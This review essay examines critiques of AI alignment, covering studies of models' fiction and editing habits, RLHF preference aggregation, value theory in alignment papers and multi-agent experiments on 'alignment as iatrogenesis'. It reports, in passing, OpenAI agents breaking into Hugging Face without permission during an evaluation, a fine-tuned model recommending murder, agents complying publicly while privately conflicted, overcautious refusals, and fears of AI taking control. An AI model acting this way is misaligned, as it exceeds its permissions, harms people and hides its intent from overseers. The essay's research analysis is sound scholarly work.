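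Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contained any of the 11 words most typical of the models' fiction. That share rose from 3 percent in the examples the model learned to imitate to 8 percent in the preference data and 11 percent in the data for reinforcement learning. The lighthouse in ChatGPT's ghost story could be a coincidence, and nobody has run the same search for pirates. But frequency on the internet poorly explains what models write by default, and Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment favours stories without adult content or copyrighted characters. If they are right, Hristova and colleagues underestimated how much alignment shaped the stories in their experiment.

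### What happens when AI edits people's writing

For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite 300 personal stories. They all moved the stories in the same direction on all 13 measures of style. When asked to improve a story, they used on average 31 percent fewer contractions, 9 percent fewer first-person pronouns and 67 percent more commas. "I'm absolutely broken", from a story about a break-up, became "I am absolutely broken".

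Some of this fits the *Ulysses* experiment. Abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common, and words such as "because" became rarer. The rewritten stories were also more predictable to an older language model, GPT-2, which is roughly what the authors mean by economy of information. But here too, vocabulary became more varied, by about 53 percent on one measure.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared models' revisions with people's. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and gave the drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes of many kinds, whereas the models made large changes that pushed the essays in a common direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.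 One student had argued that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons". A model asked only to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the student's point.

In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Neutral essays were 69 percent more common among those who relied on it heavily than among those without one. The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People who had the chatbot but used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of people without one. However, participants chose how much to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

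### Training, settings and instructions

Neither editing study included a pretrained model, so neither can show how much of the change comes from alignment. Van Nuenen tested some other possible causes. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, barely changed the pattern. Asking a model to "rewrite" a story had about the same effect as asking it to "improve" one. Asking it to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by 32 percent, but most measures still moved in the same direction.

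Instructions had a larger effect on metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt, for example by telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Another technique, verbalized sampling, is meant to recover variety without retraining by prompting the model for several answers and their probabilities in a single reply. Karouzos and colleagues, however, conclude that changes made after training cannot fully repair the loss of variety.

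So models have their own editing habits, which instructions weaken but don't remove. The *Ulysses* experiment cannot separate the effects of those habits from the effects of its instructions. It also used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI can add hidden instructions to every conversation, and these may have affected the results. Replacing Buck Mulligan with "[Entity]" is a far more drastic change than any in the editing studies, and the word "redact" is the most likely reason.

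### Prompting as alignment

Hristova and colleagues also count prompting as alignment, since users adapt to the machine. Their main example is QuickSilver OS, a prompt that imitates a computer's operating system, which people paste into a chatbot to turn it into a general assistant. It starts with "/execute_prompt", lists commands such as "/travel_planner" and "/finance_manager", and introduces an assistant called Wall-E that tracks the user's progress with points. The model has no such commands built in. It continues the text it receives, and a prompt that looks like a command menu makes replies in the same style more likely.

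Hristova, Magee and Soldatić compare the appeal of such prompts to magic, since people hope the right formula will give them direct control of the machine. They cite user reports and a 2023 study of medical calculation questions, which suggest that mock code works no better than asking for step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language. They also mention LMQL, a prompt language from ETH Zurich, as if it followed much the same logic. But unlike QuickSilver OS, which is prose that resembles a program, LMQL is real software that runs outside the model and can restrict which tokens it produces.

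Users are right that wording matters, as the poet prompt shows, even if they are often wrong about which wording helps. It is less clear whether adapting their wording to a model should be called "alignment". RLHF changes a model for everyone who uses it, while a prompt affects one conversation, and people usually write it to get something they already want. Typing keywords into a search engine is a similar adjustment, and few people would call it alignment. But the 2024 position paper on "bidirectional" alignment, like "The Problem of Alignment", uses the word for people's adjustment to AI as well as AI's adjustment to people. The term would be more than a metaphor if there were evidence that the new habits last after the conversation ends.

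### AI-favoured words in human language

Most of the evidence on this concerns how much text AI has helped to write. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) cite an estimate that people used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also cite estimates that by late that year AI had assisted with about 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent of the text of corporate ones. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis in which a detection program classed 21 percent of the peer reviews for a major 2026 AI conference as AI-generated.

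These figures show that AI-assisted text is common, but not that people now write differently when they work alone. A scientist who lets a chatbot polish an abstract may talk and write emails as before. Studies of writing with AI help have the same limit. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes two experiments that measured texts people had produced with a model's help. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, essays by different people became more alike when the writers used an instruction-tuned model. In Doshi and Hauser's, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

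Speech is a better test, because a chatbot cannot edit an unscripted conversation. Liapis and Panagopoulos report a study by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. The rise could have other causes, since words go in and out of fashion, but Yakura and colleagues also found that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to it, which makes AI influence more plausible. The study is the most direct support for the article's closing claim that models steer how people use language, though it concerns individual words and not what people are able to express.

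Liapis and Panagopoulos also distinguish norms from regularities, which are recurring patterns in how people use language. The rise in AI-favoured words is a regularity. Evidence of a norm would have to include people enforcing it, such as an editor who sends back a plain sentence because it lacks the polish readers have come to expect from AI.

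## Human values and control: who sets the norm

If alignment affects how people write as well as what chatbots produce, it matters who decides what counts as a fault. Hristova and colleagues approach this question through the history of medicine, in which doctors decided who needed treatment based on their ideas of what was normal.

### The model as a patient

The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem criticised a nineteenth-century doctrine that illness differs from health only in degree. The physiologist Claude Bernard, for instance, saw diabetes as an excess of something normal, since healthy people also have sugar in their blood. On that view, a doctor cures a patient by bringing a quantity back into its normal range. Canguilhem replied that diabetes changes how the whole body works and what the patient can do. For him, illness is a different way of living, and the patient's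 experience of it comes before any measurement.

Michel Foucault studied how institutions classified and corrected people they regarded as deviant. *Madness and Civilization*, which the article cites, describes how European authorities locked up mad people alongside the poor and idle, and later put them in asylums that taught them to watch and restrain themselves.

Hristova and colleagues argue that alignment repeats Bernard's mistake by treating a false or offensive answer as a matter of "quantitative intensities" and adjusting the model's numbers until the fault goes away. They think the word "hallucination" casts the model as a patient and sets a crude target, because preventing hallucination just means preventing falsehood.

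Even InstructGPT had a less crude target than that. A model can also decline to answer, and when Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the aligned ones leaned towards true but uninformative answers. The researchers had also asked contractors to reward humility, which they suspect went too far. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The medical comparison does fit here, since the attempt to reduce overconfidence seems to have made the model too cautious.

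The comparison between retraining a language model and medically correcting a person is weaker when one considers who gets hurt. A person whom doctors wrongly class as deviant can lose their freedom or their way of life, and has good reason to object. Nobody has shown that a language model has interests that retraining could harm. But if a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, the child suffers whatever one thinks of norms. Canguilhem's standard favours correcting the model here, because he started from the complaints of those who suffer, who in this case are the users and the people around them.

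The analogy is more convincing when the supposed deviant is a person. A chatbot that edits everyone's prose towards one style treats some writers' habits as faults, and those writers can be harmed by this.

### The people who do the correcting

Hristova and colleagues also point out that alignment depends on workers whom the public rarely sees. They use the writer Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for automation that relies on hidden and often badly paid human labour. Their examples include workers in Kenya, whose labour OpenAI used for less than $2 an hour, according to *TIME* magazine, and ChatGPT's users, whose conversations the company may use for training without paying them. The Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of violence and abuse to train a filter. This is different from ranking answers, but both jobs build workers' judgements into the product.

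The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, but OpenAI's staff set much of the standard they applied. Ouyang and colleagues selected the contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' labels, wrote their instructions, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Even then, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and the researchers usually had just one of them judge each comparison to save money.

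In Hristova and colleagues' view, this collective labour has an averaging effect of its own. The result can be harsher than an average. A reward model typically learns scores for which the difference between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B. The odds are 7 to 3, so the difference in score is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before RLHF, the formula for RLHF turns this into

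odds of A over B = (7/3)^(1/β)

where β is again the size of the penalty for moving away from the old model. With β = 1, the model gives A 70 percent of the time, just as the raters would. With β = 0.5 it gives A 84 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9 percent. The preference of almost a third of the raters has then practically vanished from the output.

Ouyang and colleagues recognised that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

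### Do alignment papers say what values are?

Hristova, Magee and Soldatić argue that alignment pushes models towards "pre-imagined human values" and reduces those values to single terms such as "helpfulness". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test this claim most directly in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four influential papers, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a set of questions about how it treats values.

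| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.37 |
| Names no group whose values it means | 91% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Relies on maximising utility | 87% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.20 |
| Describes values without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.07 |

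Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and every figure here is well below that. The figures are low partly because one answer was much more common than the others on some questions. Two people who each said "no" at random nine times out of ten would agree 82 percent of the time, so even high agreement on such questions can produce a low alpha.

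The findings on preferences and named groups are therefore stronger than their alphas suggest. The last two rows are weak on any measure, because the annotators agreed on little more than half the papers. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at about 85 percent, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70 percent. They also report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 percent of the papers with human raters did not. These figures cannot both be right, because 29 papers are 31 percent of the whole sample, so at most 69 percent of the papers with human raters could have omitted the number.

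The sample also makes this result more likely, because all four starting papers deal with training models on human preferences or similar feedback, and papers citing them can be expected to do the same. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that maximising utility is built into RLHF. Not every technical paper needs to define values, just as an engineer can improve a voting machine without saying who should win the election. Papers that promise alignment with "human values" without specifying which humans are harder to excuse.

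These findings support the complaint that the field works with a thin idea of values, but they count against the word "pre-imagined". If most papers do not define values, their authors can hardly have settled them in advance. The raters and the people who write the raters' instructions then decide what the values are.

Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace human raters with language models because people are slow, expensive or inconsistent. This reduces the hidden labour but makes the source of the standard harder to trace, since the judging model learned its standards from earlier training.

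### What alignment researchers had already said

No alignment researcher appears to have answered the article in print, but several had raised the same problem before it came out, and their work supplies a reply.

Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, questioned what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load in whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward over time. This suits moral theories that aim for the greatest total good, but it is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them would do more good overall. The training method may limit which values a machine can have. This is close to the concern raised in the article about a single reward scale.

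Gabriel also argued that learning values from people's behaviour does not avoid the moral question, because somebody must still choose whose behaviour to learn from. Since people disagree deeply about morality, he thought theorists should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than try to identify the true ones.

Ouyang and colleagues were equally direct that the preferences they used came from the contractors, themselves and OpenAI's customers. The customers supplied the prompts and came mostly from a waiting list that began with the company's employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source, and they thought it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once.

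The closest match to the article comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*. Hristova, Magee and Soldatić end by recommending speech act theory, the study of what people do with words, as a richer way to think about alignment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had already used it for that purpose. They distinguished five kinds of utterance, each with its own test:

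- A statement of fact should match the world.
- Advice should serve ends that the listener has reason to pursue.
- An expression of feeling should reflect a state of mind, which makes "I'm so angry right now" puzzling from a chatbot.
- A declaration, such as declaring war, works only if the speaker has the authority to make it.
- A promise is good if the speaker keeps it.

They concluded that there is unlikely to be a "single evaluative yardstick" for everything a chatbot says. Norms also vary with the type of conversation. A journal article needs precise claims and citations, a school textbook may simplify, and scientists discussing ideas may follow hunches. They treated creative exchange as another separate case, as a defender of Joyce would want. But they were proposing ideals, and a developer who adopts them still has to work out how to train a model to follow them.

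In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues drew on the same intellectual tradition as the article. For the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, an empty signifier is a term that different groups can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. Kirk and colleagues argued that "alignment" works this way until somebody has to collect data. Researchers must then decide which qualities to measure and who defines them. Researchers who write a detailed definition treat disagreement between raters as error, while those who let raters use their own definitions treat it as information about how people differ. One early paper on summarising text took both views on the same page, calling the evaluation of summaries "subjective" and the raters' disagreement "noise".

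In a 2024 critique that Smart and colleagues took as a starting point, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rejected the idea that preferences adequately represent values. A smoker may prefer a cigarette now and still value their health. The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, connects the focus on preferences with economics, which describes how people consume goods in terms of satisfying preferences.

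The article's criticism therefore applies less to these researchers than to the everyday technical work that Smart and colleagues sampled. Much of that work came after Gabriel's paper and did not address its questions.

Developers' documents have also moved beyond single terms. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (2026) organised its guidance for models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company dropped much of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. Outsiders can read and criticise the document, but OpenAI writes it and sets the limits within which a user's wishes count.

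### Control without a full theory of value

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a fellow at Google, thinks alignment is not technically hard at all. In a passage reproduced in *What ought AI do?*, he says the hard part is the "ages old and political" matter of choosing the rules and deciding who chooses them. This is too optimistic about the technical side. Betley and colleagues' model began to recommend murder after training on insecure code, though nobody had chosen that as a rule.

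Many alignment researchers worry most about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by running software. These researchers can reply to Hristova and colleagues that some actions are unacceptable whatever the correct theory of value is. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. One can call this a failure without knowing what people ultimately value, because the agents had no permission.

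Gabriel called this kind of aim "minimalist" because it means tying AI to some plausible account of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, without looking for the best account. In a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Burns and colleagues similarly assumed that researchers working on very capable models could avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" without first solving hard philosophical questions about values.

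The reply counters the claim that alignment has no standard to correct from, but it leaves open who sets the norm, because somebody has to give permission. An agent that never exceeds its instructions could still run a company's surveillance of its staff exactly as the managers asked.

Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) develop this second worry in *Desired behaviors*. They distinguish an "is" normativity, the patterns a model finds in its data, from an "ought" normativity, the values developers add to steer it away from unwanted behaviour. Hristova and colleagues draw a very similar contrast between what is common in text and what a company will accept. Schwerzmann and Campolo argue that alignment bridges "is" and "ought" by treating the gap between them as a problem of control, and that this weakens people's capacity to make deeper ethical judgements and political decisions about how to live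 with AI.

Attention to control can crowd out other questions, such as whether to automate a job. But political decisions also depend on control. If a parliament bars AI agents from reading medical records, the ban does little unless the agents comply. Showing that the focus on control weakens judgement would require evidence that people who think about control become less able or less willing to discuss other questions.

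Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, share the suspicion of technical solutions but start from the fear that AI agents could take control of human affairs. They object to discussing alignment as if it were like building the atomic bomb, a scientific project with a clear goal that a big enough effort would reach. In their view, this framing wrongly takes for granted that:

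- a system is either aligned or not;
- alignment is a natural category, not one that people have drawn up;
- the problem is mainly technical and scientific;
- a solution is realistically achievable;
- researchers can clearly define and measure success.

The first assumption is doubtful because results like those for InstructGPT don't give a single yes-or-no answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but about as much without that instruction. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

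Unlike Hristova and colleagues, Friederich and Dung conclude that people who believe the alignment problem will soon be solved may accept faster development and deployment of AI than is responsible. The critique of a simplified idea of alignment can therefore support more caution about dangerous AI.

### An experiment on alignment as illness

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, takes the medical comparison much further than Hristova and colleagues do. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment, and Fukui argues that alignment itself produces disorders in groups of models. Fukui also uses Foucault's idea of pastoral power, in which an authority governs people by caring for them, as a shepherd does, and has them confess and examine themselves. Fukui sees the same pattern in constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written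 principles.

In the experiments, four AI agents lived in a simulated research institute for seven days. On each turn, an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one other agent, or write a private monologue. One series of 141 runs varied whether the agents knew that a filter was censoring one of them. In another series of 121 runs, the model Llama 3.3 had no system prompt, a standard safety prompt, or a long prompt that added six principles and an instruction to check every message against them.

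Fukui measured disorder with two scores, built from how far an agent's monologues (m), sexual words (s) and protective words (p) were above or below average:

collective pathology = m + s − p

dissociation = m + p − s

Dissociation is meant to capture agents that comply outwardly but are privately in conflict. In every combination of language and censorship, average dissociation was between −2.41 and −0.23 without a prompt and rose to between 1.23 and 1.72 with the long prompt.

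These scores are not enough to support the conclusion. They add up to 2m, so any agent that writes more monologues than average must score above zero on at least one of them, regardless of what it writes. Because the long prompt calls for ethical principles and self-examination, an agent that simply obeyed it would probably use more protective words, fewer sexual ones and perhaps more monologues. This would raise its dissociation score even without inner conflict. Fukui constructed this score after seeing the pattern it describes, and acknowledges that it needs a new test with the measures fixed in advance.

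The content of the monologues is more interesting than the word counts. In one condition with the long prompt, 67 percent of the monologues in the first five runs expressed conflict, such as embarrassment about discussing sexual desire, right after the agent had complied in public. None did in the comparable English runs without a prompt. But here, too, the agents had instructions to examine themselves, and writing down doubts is one way to follow those instructions.

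The evidence on censorship is weaker. Hidden censorship produced higher collective pathology than visible censorship in seven of eight comparisons, which Fukui reports as statistically significant (p = 0.035). That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but in the censored runs the four models shared the same groups and reacted to one another. When Fukui compared hidden censorship with no censorship, only one of eight results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In Japanese, GPT-4o and Grok-2 scored higher without censorship. The uncensored groups also contained four copies of one model, while the censored groups were mixed, so the difference may come from the mix of models rather than the censorship.

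Above all, the second series varied prompts given to a model that had already been through alignment training. To find out whether the training causes the effect, researchers would need versions of one pretrained model that differ only in how developers aligned them. As a further control, they could ask agents to monitor themselves for something neutral, such as spelling. Fukui plans to test the principles and the self-monitoring separately.

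Fukui does not suggest abandoning alignment, and says that "pathology" here implies nothing about what the agents experience. Fukui advises looking for side effects as carefully as for benefits, and testing groups of agents in more than one language. In these runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet under hidden censorship scored high on collective pathology in Japanese and on dissociation in English. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this difference, whatever the two scores measure.
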